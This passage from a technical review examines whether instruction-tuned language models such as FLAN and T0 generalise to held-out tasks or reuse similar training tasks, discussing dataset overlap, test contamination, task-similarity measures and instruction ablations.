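| Yes/no question | Given the first sentence, is the museum closed now? | Yes | Yes, in BoolQ | Not in BoolQ | Depends on type and source |

The entry for BoolQ under FLAN is an inference, since Wei and colleagues do not list each model's tuning data. Their appendix places BoolQ in the reading-comprehension cluster, and paraphrase is the only extra cluster they say they removed for NLI. Their experiment adding training clusters one at a time supports the inference. Of the twelve clusters, they held out three, also left out paraphrase and mixed, and tuned on the other seven, which must have included reading comprehension.

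BoolQ, as FLAN formatted it, closely resembles NLI. The sample BoolQ prompt in the appendix gives a passage, then "Can we conclude that" and a question, then the options "no" and "yes". The sample RTE prompt gives a passage, asks "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that", quotes a statement, and lists "yes" and "no". A model tuned on BoolQ has practised reading a passage and judging whether a conclusion holds, with nearly the same wording and the same two possible answers as in RTE.

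BoolQ and RTE still differ in what "no" means. The BoolQ sample asks whether someone can get Canadian citizenship through a grandfather, and the answer is "no" because the passage lists the ways to acquire citizenship and this is not one of them. In the RTE sample, the passage reports a Vatican document about sex-change procedures, and the statement is that such operations are becoming more common. The answer is again "no", although the passage does not mention how common they are. A habit learned from BoolQ would therefore help with RTE but would not give the right answer on every item. It would help less with ANLI, which has a third answer for statements that the passage neither supports nor contradicts.

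T0's training excluded BoolQ because the team had set aside every dataset that OpenAI used to evaluate GPT-3, not because BoolQ resembles NLI. Of the T0 models, only T0++ trained on BoolQ, and it beat T0+ on all five held-out NLI datasets by 3 to 20 points. T0++ also added five other datasets, so the improvement can't be credited to BoolQ alone. Still, FLAN and T0 each trained on one task closely related to NLI and left out the other.

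### The dispute over paraphrase

Wei and colleagues considered paraphrase too similar to NLI to keep, although they note that researchers usually treat the two as distinct. The T0 team disagreed and gave two reasons. One is that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both:

paraphrase(A, B) = entails(A, B) and entails(B, A)

One of the team checked ANLI and RTE by hand and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases. A model that applied a perfect paraphrase test to RTE would therefore answer "no" to nearly every pair, including the entailed ones, and score about 50%. T0 scored 81%, so it can't have been using a strict paraphrase test.

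Judging entailment and judging sameness of meaning may still draw on the same skills, despite the difference in direction. A entails B exactly when A means the same as "A and B". In the museum example, "The museum closed for good in March" means the same as "The museum closed for good in March and is no longer open". Someone who can judge sameness of meaning can therefore judge entailment by comparing A with "A and B". T0 was not given such pairs, but practice in comparing the meanings of two sentences plausibly helps with both tasks.

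A model may also learn something looser than strict paraphrase, such as whether two sentences have similar content. It would then rank many entailed pairs above unrelated ones and score higher on RTE without learning that entailment runs in one direction. PAWS works against this shortcut because it contains pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. How much it did so in T0 is unknown.

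The other reason comes from an earlier study by Yada Pruksachatkun and colleagues. According to the T0 team, it showed that training on QQP before RTE gave worse results than training on RTE alone. But the model in that comparison was trained on labelled RTE examples and T0 was not, so the useful comparison for T0 is between some paraphrase training and no related training. The drop after QQP could even come from the similarity of the two tasks, because a model that has learned to answer "no" whenever one sentence contains more than the other has to unlearn this for RTE. The result also covers only one of the three paraphrase datasets.

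Tuning a version of T0 without its paraphrase datasets would directly test how much its NLI result depended on them, but the T0 paper reports no such model. FLAN offers indirect evidence that each task type can improve without data from the other. Tuning raised its scores on RTE and all three rounds of ANLI with paraphrase data removed, and raised its MRPC score from 53.7 to 69.1 with NLI data removed. These results make it unlikely that T0's NLI result depended entirely on paraphrase data, but they leave open how much that data contributed to its score of 81 on RTE. FLAN's evidence is also imperfect because its tuning mixture probably included BoolQ.

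### Other tasks inside question answering

Question answering makes it harder to hold out a task type strictly, because almost any task can be phrased as a question. The T0 team concede that their question-answering datasets may contain entailment or coreference questions, in which case those types would not have been strictly held out. In ReCoRD, their example, the model fills a gap in a news passage with the right name. They describe all of its questions as amounting to identifying a referent, which is the task in coreference resolution. ReCoRD was not in T0's tuning data, but only because it belongs to SuperGLUE, which the team had reserved. They considered it impractical to inspect every other dataset and remove such questions.

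At least one dataset of this kind got through. T0's tuning data includes Quoref, which its creators describe as a reading-comprehension dataset with "questions requiring coreferential reasoning". T0 was therefore trained on coreference through questions about passages, even though its team counted coreference resolution as held out. FLAN has the same gap, since its mixed cluster includes ReCoRD and Wei and colleagues don't mention removing that cluster when they tested coreference.

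The overlap helped neither model much on Winogrande, where T0 scored only ten points above guessing and FLAN scored slightly below its base model. Practice with the same underlying skill does not seem to be enough if the new items look different or are much harder. A task that overlaps with the tuning data is not wholly new, but the model may not have benefited from the overlap.

Even the type labels are partly a matter of judgement. The T0 team write that sorting questions by content makes more sense in principle, since people regard a history exam and a physics exam as different tasks, but that the line between common sense and ordinary reading is too blurred to use. They label ARC, a set of school science questions, as multiple-choice question answering in the text of their appendix but as closed-book question answering in their list of datasets. FLAN's developers also admit that their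 clusters are somewhat subjective.

### Test items in the pretraining data

Hold-out rules apply only to the tuning data. A base model's pretraining data covers a large part of the web and may include the test items. T5, the model behind T0, was pretrained on C4, a collection of web pages, so the T0 team searched C4 for text from their tests. They split the test inputs into 16-token sequences, looked for exact matches, and inspected the flagged items by hand. For NLI, they counted premises and hypotheses separately.

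| Test text | Items with a match in C4 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI premises | 337 of 1,000 | 33.7% |
| ANLI hypotheses | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% |
| RTE premises | 329 of 3,000 | 11.0% |
| RTE hypotheses | 156 of 3,000 | 5.2% |
| HellaSwag | 912 of 10,000 | 9.1% |
| Winogrande | 0 of 1,767 | 0% |

The high counts for premises overstate the problem, because dataset builders tend to take premises from the web and have people write the hypotheses. If C4 contains a premise but not its hypothesis, the model has not seen how the two are related during pretraining. The RTE hypotheses that appear in C4 are mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", which could help a model that answers from knowledge instead of from the premise. HellaSwag is the most exposed because its task is to choose the right ending for a passage, and when the passage comes from a web page, the right ending is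 on the same page.

A rough upper limit shows how much this could matter. If a model answers every matched item correctly and would otherwise have guessed, the gain from the matches is

maximum gain = share of matched items × (100 − chance)

Verbatim exposure could add at most 0.091 × 75, or about 7 points, on HellaSwag, 2.6 points for RTE hypotheses, and 0.4 for ANLI hypotheses. T0 scores 31 points above chance on RTE, so verbatim exposure can explain only a small part of that margin. These limits do not account for reworded copies, or for web pages that set out similar exercises with other sentences, from which a model could have learned the task itself.

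FLAN's developers marked a test item as possibly contaminated if it shared a run of roughly 13 words with the pretraining data, then compared FLAN's score on the clean items with its score on all of them. Only 14 of the 1,000 items in the first round of ANLI were clean, but 97% of the overlaps were in the passage, not the hypothesis. On RTE, FLAN scored 84.2 on the clean items and 84.1 overall. Excluding a few datasets that overlapped almost entirely, FLAN scored more than 1% lower on clean items than overall only on ReCoRD and PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. In both, the task is to find the best continuation of a text.

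Contamination probably did matter for LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. GPT-3's developers estimated that 57% of its test items were in their training data. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 72.5, while T0 scored at most 40.5, even with GPT-3's prompt and version of the dataset. The T0 team suspects the overlap explains part of this gap and left LAMBADA out of its evaluation.

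### What it is worth to have seen a dataset

The tuning mixtures for T0's larger variants include some of the test datasets, which allows a direct comparison of performance before and after a dataset is added. The scores below are median accuracies for the last variant trained without each dataset and the first trained with it. WSC is a coreference dataset.

| Dataset | Chance | Before | After | Change |
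|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 33.65 (T0) | 85.79 (T0+) | +52.14 |
| WiC | 50 | 55.49 (T0+) | 69.98 (T0++) | +14.49 |
| WSC | 50 | 64.42 (T0+) | 69.71 (T0++) | +5.29 |
| COPA | 50 | 93.88 (T0+) | 93.75 (T0++) | −0.13 |

Each step also added other datasets, so the change in each row is not due only to the dataset named there. Still, the gain from training on a dataset ranges from zero on COPA, where the model was already near the top, to 52 points on HellaSwag.

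The HellaSwag figure overstates how much T0 had to learn. Following a suggestion by Wei and colleagues about tasks that continue a text, the T0 team reran HellaSwag without an instruction, giving the model only the passage and ranking the four endings. Without further training, the median rose from 33.65 to 57.93, about the same as FLAN's score. Close to half of the 52 points therefore came from the form of the prompt, and the remaining 28 are a better estimate of what training on HellaSwag added. Removing the instruction made little difference on Winogrande, where accuracy without it was 62.15, so the effect doesn't hold for all tasks that resemble text continuation.

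The HellaSwag results also show that "unseen" can refer to the material or to the form of the request. T0 had not trained on the dataset in either test, but it scored 24 points higher when given the bare passage, which was much closer to the text that the base model had learned to continue. A low score on a held-out task may therefore mean that the request was unfamiliar, not that the model was unable to do the task.

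### Degrees of novelty

OPT-IML, from Meta, tests its models on task categories absent from tuning, on new tasks from categories included in tuning, and on new instances of tasks used in tuning. This is more informative than a single division into seen and unseen because it shows how much performance falls at each step away from the training data.

The T0 results also include the middle step. T0+ added ten datasets to the tuning data, including HellaSwag, the first sentence-completion dataset. COPA and StoryCloze, also sentence completion, were still new to T0+. Their medians rose by about 3 and 2.5 points, while HellaSwag's rose by 52. COPA and StoryCloze had little room to improve because both started above 90, but training on one dataset of a type is clearly not equivalent to training on all of them.

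These levels depend on task-type labels, which don't measure how far a task is from the training tasks. T0 scored 94.7 on StoryCloze and 33.65 on HellaSwag, though both belonged to a fully held-out type. NLI was fully held out for T0 if paraphrase counts as a different type, but it was a near neighbour of a trained type in the view of Wei and colleagues. If BoolQ stayed in FLAN's training data, FLAN's NLI test had a new label but familiar wording and answers. A test can use training items in a new format, new items in a familiar format, or a new type of question about a passage from the training data.

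"Unseen" is therefore a matter of degree. A test can be new in its items, its source texts, the judgement it requires, the wording of the prompt or the output space, and each hold-out rule controls only some of these. None of the three rules sets a minimum distance between a test task and the nearest training task, which would require a measure of how similar two tasks are.

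## Similarity to training tasks as an explanation

The template-retrieval account depends on how similar a test task is to the training tasks, which the hold-out rules don't measure. If the account is right, a model should do well on a new task when the tuning data contained something similar and badly when it didn't. Several teams have measured task similarity, either to test this idea or to make tuning more efficient.

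### The claim and the argument for it

In the notation introduced earlier, template retrieval is the claim that for a held-out task t

M(I_t, x) ≈ f_s(x), where s is the training task whose examples most resemble (I_t, x)

Here f_s is the procedure the model learned during tuning for mapping inputs of task s to outputs. It need not be a separate part of the network. The instruction I_t affects the output only by helping to determine s, after which the model treats x as an example of s.

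For example, under template retrieval, a model tuned on yes/no questions about passages would treat an NLI premise as the passage and the hypothesis as the question. Since it never learned when to answer "neither", it should make errors particularly on items where that is the correct answer.

In a looser version of this explanation, the model combines procedures from several similar tasks, or draws on similar examples from any task. This version is more plausible but harder to refute, because with hundreds of training tasks, some combination will resemble almost any held-out task.

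The argument for template retrieval has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Held-out tasks lie near tasks in the tuning data.
2. The nearer a held-out task lies to the tuning data, the better the tuned model does on it.
3. Therefore the model succeeds on held-out tasks by reusing what it learned for the near ones.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because similarity to training tasks might help for some other reason. For instance, similar training examples might show the model what form the answer should take.

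### Measuring nearness

He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, compare individual examples instead of tasks. People decide where one task ends and another begins, and the researchers suspect that a model may find two examples from different tasks alike and two from the same task quite different. They give the text of each example, the instruction followed by the answer, to a small separate model that converts it into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The distance between two embeddings A and B is

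d(A, B) = −(A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and the minus sign turns it into a distance. The distance ranges from −1, when the embeddings point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. He and colleagues calculate a training example's distance from a whole test set as a weighted sum of its average distance to all the test items and its distance to the nearest one, but they don't state the weights.

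In an invented example, each embedding has only two numbers. The test set has an NLI item at (1, 0) and a story-ending item at (0, 1). The training data has a paraphrase question at (24, 7) and a question about a passage at (4, 3). The paraphrase embedding has length √(24² + 7²) = 25, so its distance to the NLI item is −24/25, or −0.96.

| Training example | Distance to NLI item | Distance to story item | Average | Minimum | Equal weights |
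|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase question | −0.96 | −0.28 | −0.62 | −0.96 | −0.79 |
| Passage question | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −0.80 | −0.75 |

The paraphrase question is nearer to the training data by minimum distance, while the passage question is nearer by average distance. With equal weights, the paraphrase question is nearer overall, but the passage question becomes nearer once the average gets more than two thirds of the weight. Even in this small case, which question counts as nearer depends on how the two distances are weighted, which has nothing to do with the language model.

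The embedded text includes the answer, which probably makes two examples that both end in "yes" look somewhat closer. The measure also requires the answers to the test items, so it can describe how training and test data relate, but a model facing a new task can't use it to find a similar one.

Such a measure can't easily test the first premise, that held-out tasks lie near training tasks, because every task has a nearest training task, however distant. A test would need a threshold for "near", and He and colleagues don't set one. Their main experiments also make nearness likely. They split the 1,825 tasks in the Flan-mini collection at random, 1,600 for training and 225 for testing, so many test tasks probably had others of the same type in training. When whole task types are held out, the best evidence is still the overlap between individual datasets, such as BoolQ and RTE. WiC has no obvious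 relative in T0's tuning data, and T0 did poorly on it, as template retrieval would predict. But T0 also did poorly on Winogrande, even though its tuning data included Quoref, a coreference dataset.

### The first 160 examples

He and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and saved a copy after every ten training steps of 16 examples each. On the unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, its scores on ROUGE and on exact matches with the reference rose from about 15 to over 35 in the first ten steps, or 160 examples. The training set had 746 tasks, so if the examples came in random order, the model had seen fewer than a quarter of them, most only once.

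One example seems unlikely to teach a model the procedure for a task, so the early gain fits better with the idea that the model already had most of what it needed. The researchers describe the gain as unlocking the ability to follow instructions.

The gain may also be less impressive than it looks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, copying the input scored 14.2 and copying a solved example's output scored 28.5. LLaMA-2 started at about the level of copying the input. Since He and colleagues' prompts for these tasks also contained two solved examples, much of its rise could have come from learning to stop after a short answer in the form that the examples show. The comparison is rough because He and colleagues scored only 120 sampled test items.

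They prefer to measure progress by loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Loss is steadier than ROUGE, and it reached its lowest point within 50 steps on Super-NaturalInstructions, on T0's data and on Flan-mini. But it doesn't show whether the model would write the right answer. A model that has learned only that the answer is "yes" or "no", but not which one is correct, has a much lower loss than one that predicts a paragraph.

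### Nearest first and farthest first

The same team then tested whether the order of the training data matters. They took up to 20 examples of each Flan-mini training task, 28,751 in all, and tuned LLaMA-2 on the same examples in three orders: nearest to the test set first, farthest first, and random.

He and colleagues report the resulting losses as curves, without a table of values. The loss on unseen tasks fell fastest, and to a low level, when the nearest examples came first. It stayed higher when the farthest came first than when the order was random. Sorting individual examples also worked better than sorting whole tasks by their average embedding, which supports the researchers' view that task labels are a poor guide to similarity.

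The experiment shows less about timing than the paper's title suggests. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, followed a cosine schedule, which normally shrinks it towards zero by the end of training. Early examples therefore change the model more than late ones. Putting near examples first is partly a way of giving them more weight, so the result is evidence that near examples help, but it doesn't settle whether their timing matters in itself.

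The researchers also thought their similarity score was too crude. The average is the same whether the test items are bunched together or spread out, and the minimum reflects only one test item. They replaced the score with Test-centric Multi-turn Arrangement, which doesn't require anyone to choose weights. In each round, the method finds the nearest training example still in the pool for each test item, then removes the examples it found. It repeats this until the pool is empty. In the invented example, the paraphrase question is nearest to the NLI item and the passage question is nearest to the story item, so both belong to the first round.

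With this arrangement, nearest-first order again gave the lowest loss and farthest-first the highest. The result held on Flan-mini and on two conversation datasets that have no task labels, ShareGPT and NoRobots.

The most informative comparison drew its examples from a pool of over a million. The models included one tuned only on the nearest examples, one tuned only on the farthest, and one tuned on far examples and then near ones. The third model's loss followed the farthest-only model's until about step 950, when the near examples began, and then fell further. Since the two models had been alike until then, the near examples very probably caused the drop.

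This is good evidence for a causal version of the second premise, at least for loss. It doesn't justify the paper's broader claim that zero-shot generalization during instruction tuning is "a form of similarity-based generalization", because far data could still help a lot even if near data help more. The farthest-only model comes closest to testing whether far data help little, but without its task scores we can't tell how many test tasks it could do.

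He and colleagues acknowledge that they made only a few runs on a single model and that their distance measures lack a strong theoretical basis. They leave it to future work to test the quantitative form of the second premise, that distance predicts how well a model does on new data. The curves for single tasks are also unstable. In one arrangement, the loss on some test tasks dropped suddenly, sometimes just as the model reached a very similar training example. But when they drew a different handful of test items from one such task, the drop disappeared.

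### One well-chosen task

If models succeed on held-out tasks by reusing a similar training task, a single suitable training task might be enough. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, using 36 of T0's tuning datasets and their 296 prompt templates. For each template, they trained an adapter (a small set of extra parameters) on the 3-billion-parameter T5 model that T0-3B was built from, leaving the rest of the model fixed. This produced 296 "experts", each tuned on one dataset with one prompt wording.

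They then tested the experts on T0's eleven held-out datasets. Seven experts had a higher mean accuracy than T0-3B, which had trained on all the tasks together. The best had trained on Cosmos QA, the multiple-choice common-sense dataset. On eight further tasks that require written answers, such as simplifying Wikipedia sentences and writing haiku, the best expert had trained on SAMSum, a set of dialogues with summaries.

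| System (3 billion parameters) | Mean on 11 held-out datasets | Mean on 8 writing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, tuned on all tasks | 51.43 | 37.98 |
| Cosmos QA expert | 54.63 | not reported |
| SAMSum expert | 42.28 | 44.81 |
| Expert picked automatically by similarity | 53.48 | 32.61 |
| Best expert for each task | 63.37 | 51.67 |

The Cosmos QA expert's lead over T0-3B comes from the tasks most like its training data. It beat T0-3B by 16.6 points on HellaSwag, 14.5 on COPA and 12.2 on StoryCloze, which all ask for a sensible choice among continuations or explanations. On the other eight datasets combined, it did slightly worse than T0-3B. On RTE it scored 49.5, no better than guessing and 11 points below T0-3B. A procedure for answering multiple-choice commonsense questions evidently carried over to choosing a story's ending but not to judging whether a statement follows from a passage.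 Template retrieval predicts this pattern. The expert's overall lead is also less surprising given that three of the eleven test datasets closely resemble Cosmos QA.

The researchers chose the best expert by its test scores, which inflates its advantage. On 13 BIG-bench tasks that they did not use to choose it, it led T0-3B by only 1.3 points. The score of 63.37 for the best expert per task is inflated even more, because it takes the highest of 296 scores on each dataset, and some of those will be high by luck, especially on a dataset as small as CB. Although it beats the 11-billion-parameter T0, which scored 60.76 in the same tests, it is best treated as an upper limit on what choosing experts could achieve.

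A system can also choose the expert without using any answers. Jang and colleagues stored embeddings of 100 training examples for each expert. For a new task, they embedded 32 unlabelled items, found the stored example nearest to each, and used the expert whose examples were matched most often. The chosen experts averaged 53.48 on the eleven held-out datasets, two points above T0-3B, but 32.61 on the writing tasks, more than five points below it.

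The automatic choice implements template retrieval directly, with an explicit search in place of whatever the network does internally, and it performs about as well as instruction tuning on held-out classification tasks. That makes the explanation credible, although it doesn't show that T0 works in the same way. The automatic choice scores ten points below the best expert per task, and even if luck raised the best experts' scores somewhat, the gap shows that the nearest task is often not the most useful one. The method had little difficulty recognising familiar tasks, since it picked an expert from the right dataset for 280 of the 296 training tasks.

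*A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) reviews a few dozen methods for reusing separately trained experts, several of which choose or blend the experts by similarity. One of these, AdapterSoup, averages the adapters whose training text is most similar to the target. It predicted text from eleven new kinds of website better than a uniform average of all the adapters.

#### Two instructions joined together

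If models work by template retrieval, they should also do poorly when an instruction asks for two familiar tasks at once, because they have a procedure for each task but none for the combination. Jang and colleagues asked mT0-3B, a multilingual relative of T0 tuned on both summarisation and translation, to summarise an English text and translate the summary into another language. Its ROUGE-L scores averaged 9.71 over five target languages, ranging from 20.4 for French to 1.8 for Korean.

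In the sample outputs for Korean and Chinese, mT0 wrote an English summary and left out the translation, as one would expect from a model that follows only one of the two procedures. But in the Spanish and French samples, it wrote a short summary in the target language. So it could combine the two tasks in some languages, and part of its failure in Korean may reflect weaker translation. The researchers say they picked these samples by hand.

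As an alternative, they trained one expert for summarisation and one for each translation pair, then merged them by adding up their changes to the base model's parameters:

θ_new = θ_pre + λ_1 (θ_1 − θ_pre) + λ_2 (θ_2 − θ_pre)

Here θ_pre is the parameters of the base model, θ_1 and θ_2 are those of the two experts, and λ_1 and λ_2 are the weights given to each expert. The merged models averaged 12.43, which is better but still low. They scored much higher than mT0 in Japanese and Korean, about the same in French and Spanish, and lower in Chinese. The comparison favors the merged models, because the researchers supplied the two experts the instruction required, whereas mT0 had to work out from the instruction which skills it needed.

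### Which training tasks carried the gains

When Jang and colleagues ranked their experts, those trained on multiple-choice question answering generalised best, especially those trained on Cosmos QA, Social IQA and DREAM, three datasets that involve common sense. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal* that training on a few key tasks, most of them question answering, gave better results on unseen tasks than training on all the tasks, and that removing the key tasks substantially hurt performance.

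Both results show that most of the benefit can come from a small part of the tuning data. Whether similarity explains this is less clear. Zhou and colleagues identify the key tasks by measuring how much training on each task helps with the others, without looking at the test tasks. This method should not work so well if a task had to resemble the test task to help. Zhou and colleagues conclude that question answering teaches general knowledge that transfers widely. Jang and colleagues offer the more modest explanation that all eleven of their test datasets are classification tasks, which the templates present as a kind of question answering. On this view, multiple-choice questions resemble all the test tasks, at least in form. The SAMSum expert's results support this explanation, since it was the best on the writing tasks and among the worst on the eleven classification datasets.

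#### Nearest neighbours

Ivison, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors*, selected individual training examples for each test dataset. They encoded up to 1,000 unlabelled items from the dataset with the base T5 model's encoder and retrieved the 500 nearest examples for each item from the pool that T0's tuning data came from. Many items shared neighbours, so each set came to at most 2% of the pool. They then tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on each set and compared it with models of the same size tuned on other selections. They tested on T0's eleven datasets and three others, including a set of legal questions.

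| Training data | Average score over 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 35.9 |
| T0-3B's full mixture | 46.5 |
| Examples sharing the most words with the test items | 45.7 |
| Random examples | 45.9 |
| Random examples, with equal shares for every task | 50.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.3 |

Ivison and colleagues emphasise that training on the nearest neighbours beat training on T0-3B's full mixture by 4.8 points with a small fraction of the data. But a random sample drawn equally from every task, with no information about the test dataset, came within a point of the nearest neighbours and beat them on six of the fourteen datasets, including RTE. Most of the 4.8 points therefore came from something other than similarity to the test dataset. Presumably a few very large datasets dominate an ordinary random sample, and drawing equally from every task prevents this.

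Balanced sampling doesn't refute the second premise, because a sample from every task also includes the tasks nearest to the test. It does show that the model can do well without anyone identifying those tasks. Nearness mattered more on some datasets than on others. On COPA, the model scored 95.0 with the nearest neighbours and 88.0 with the balanced sample, compared with 33.1 and 29.3 on HellaSwag.

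The team found something similar when they used the Super-NaturalInstructions training set as the pool. Over twelve unseen tasks, a model tuned on about 3,500 nearest neighbours scored 49.2 and one tuned on the same number of random examples scored 45.7, while Tk-Instruct, tuned on all 75,000 examples, scored 50.7. For most test datasets, the search selected no examples from most of the training datasets. The researchers conclude that most of the pool is irrelevant to any one target, and they suspect that irrelevant data can do harm. If unrelated tasks interfere with each other in tuning, a model tuned on nearest neighbours will do better partly because unrelated examples were left out, whether or not it reuses any procedure from the examples it was tuned on.

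#### Transfer from one task to another

The similarity measures so far are indirect ways to estimate whether learning one task helps with another. Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) measured this directly in *TASKWEB*, using 22 tasks and about 25,000 training runs. They tuned a model on one task, tuned it further on 1,000 examples of another, and tested whether it did better than a model that had skipped the first task, repeating each comparison with eight random seeds.

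Some results match intuition. Starting with Cosmos QA helped with Social IQA (a score of +0.15), which also has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and starting with QQP, a paraphrase dataset, hurt on Cosmos QA (−0.12). Other results do not match intuition. For example, starting with Social IQA, which covers people's motives and reactions, helped with RTE (+0.10), a natural language inference dataset.

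Transfer also often went only one way. Kim and colleagues could compare 210 pairs of tasks in both directions, and the two directions agreed, both helping or both hurting, in just 97. In the rest, one direction helped while the other did not. Distance alone cannot explain this because it is symmetric. The cosine of the angle between A and B, for example, is the same as that between B and A. Usefulness must depend on something besides closeness, such as how much a model learns from a task.

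The researchers built a selection method, TASKSHOP, that takes direction into account. It estimates how much task s would help with a new task t by combining the measured transfer from s to each intermediate task with that intermediate task's similarity to t. On a measure where 100 is a perfect ranking, its best version averaged 71.5, compared with 64.5 for the embedding search that Jang and colleagues used to pick experts. People who build such systems seem to be familiar with the limits of similarity. *Unsupervised Cross-Task Generalization via Retrieval Augmentation* (2022) uses embeddings only to find a first list of candidate examples, then applies a second model that learns to score how useful each candidate would be.

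In TASKWEB's pairwise experiments, each model also trained on 1,000 labelled examples of the target task. The results therefore show which tasks make a good starting point for learning another, but zero-shot performance may depend on different relations between tasks. The models were small, with at most 770 million parameters.

### From nearness to reuse

Together, the experiments moderately support the second premise. Nearby training examples help, more on some tasks than on others, though an example's nearness is not the same as its usefulness. There are three objections to inferring reuse from this evidence.

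Under every proposed explanation, a model should do better on tasks that resemble its training tasks. If ability selection is right, examples similar to the test task would still help most, because they call on the same ability and show the same form of answer. For example, five solved examples in the prompt brought FLAN's base model about level with FLAN on SST-2. These examples came from the test task itself but changed none of the model's parameters, so the gain can't have come from a procedure installed by tuning. If the model instead pursues the stated aim, practice with similar instructions should still make it better at understanding the next one. A correlation between similarity and success is therefore weak evidence for template retrieval over the other explanations.

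It is also doubtful that tasks close together in an embedding model's representations are close together in those of the model being tuned. He and colleagues measured distance with a small model separate from LLaMA-2. Ivison and colleagues used a better proxy, the encoder of the base model they later tuned, and found that choosing examples by shared words worked no better than choosing them at random. Different measures can also lead to very different results. On Winogrande, the model tuned on Ivison and colleagues' neighbours scored 50.6, about chance level, while the expert chosen by Jang and colleagues' method scored 61.6. The two teams' training methods also differed, but a model of this size could evidently learn something useful for Winogrande from T0's tuning data, and one of the two measures failed to identify that data.

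The last objection is that people generalise by similarity too. A handball referee will learn to referee basketball faster than a novice, and will rely on old habits at first. We don't conclude from this that the referee can't follow the rules of basketball. The important cases are those where the rulebook conflicts with habit, for instance over how many steps a player may take with the ball. A referee who follows the rulebook in those cases has used the similarity between the games without being limited by it.

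Researchers could test template retrieval by removing the training examples nearest to a test task, tuning the model again, and repeating this with larger removals. If the score stayed level until only distant examples remained, the model could not have depended on near ones. Zhou and colleagues' removal experiment shows that some tasks matter a lot, but they picked those tasks for being useful in general, not for being near a particular test task. Errors are also informative, because a model that borrows a procedure should make that procedure's mistakes, such as never choosing "neither" when its nearest training task had only two answers. And if a model gives the answer that an unusual instruction defines as correct, where the nearest training task would give a different one, then it is using the instruction for more than selecting a procedure.

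The models in these studies are small and old by present standards, with 7 billion parameters or fewer in nearly every tuning experiment. Jang and colleagues suggest that models above 11 billion parameters may suffer less from interference between tasks, in which case choosing a few similar training tasks would help less. No published study seems to have repeated these experiments on the much larger models of 2025 and 2026. Doing so would be harder, because present-day assistants train on such broad mixtures of requests that almost any ordinary test task probably has a close relative among them. A removal experiment would require finding all of those relatives and repeating the tuning without them.

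## Whether the wording of the instruction matters

If template retrieval is right, the instruction only has to help the model identify a similar training task, so much of its wording could change without changing the answer. Researchers have tested this by deleting instructions, replacing them with wrong ones and cutting them to a few words.

Here, a model uses an instruction if changing the instruction's meaning changes the output accordingly and removing its content lowers the score. Suppose the input is the film review "The jokes are old, but I laughed all the way through." The output should be "yes" if the question is whether the writer enjoyed the film, and "no" if the question is whether the review names the director. A model that returns "yes" both times is classifying sentiment regardless of the wording. In the earlier notation, when I′ differs in meaning from I_t, M(I′, x) should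 be the correct answer to I′.

A model's score may fall when the instruction is removed simply because the prompt no longer looks like those used in tuning, just as T0's score fell under a different style of instruction. Researchers can alter instructions only at test time, which shows what a finished model does with them, or during tuning as well, which shows what the model needed in order to learn.

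### Removing the instruction

Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's gains came entirely from training on many tasks at once, with the instructions adding nothing, by tuning LaMDA-PT in two other ways. In one version, each training example was a bare input and its output, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." In the other, each input began with a tag naming the task and the dataset, such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French". The table gives average scores on four held-out task types. The last row averages the untuned LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores on the same datasets. Translation scores are BLEU, so the overall average mixes different measures.

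| Tuned with | Tested with | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Bare inputs and outputs | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Tags | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Tags | Tags | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| No tuning | GPT-3-style prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |

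The model tuned on bare inputs and outputs performed about as well on held-out task types as untuned LaMDA-PT. Tuning on dozens of datasets without task descriptions therefore did not help, which is good evidence that the descriptions matter. The test was somewhat harsh, because the model was tuned without worded instructions but tested with them. The experiment also probably removed more than the wording, since the bare inputs presumably lacked the list of permitted answers that FLAN's classification prompts contain.

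Tags recovered about half of the loss. On NLI, the model tuned with tags beat FLAN, but only because it scored 83.9 on the very small CB dataset, where FLAN averaged 64.1. With FLAN's CB score, its NLI average would be 56.2, the same as FLAN's. On the other three task types, it scored 9 to 16 points lower than the model tuned with full instructions. The model tuned with tags did equally well when given tags or English instructions, although it had never seen such instructions in tuning, so some of its ability to follow them must have come from pretraining.

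Wang and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on Super-NaturalInstructions. They tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on ten kinds of prompt and tested every resulting model on all ten. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on unseen tasks for four of the ten kinds. The task identifier is a short string containing the dataset's name and the task category.

| Tuned with | Tested with identifier | Tested with definition | Tested with two examples | Tested with definition and two examples |
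|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 12.7 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 12.4 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

When the tuning and test prompts match, replacing the identifier with a definition more than doubles the score, from 21.2 to 45.0. Two solved examples without a definition score slightly higher, at 49.3, and adding the definition to them brings only another 5 points, so definitions and examples largely substitute for each other. Adding examples of incorrect outputs as well leaves the score at 54.3, and adding explanations of the examples lowers it to 52.6.

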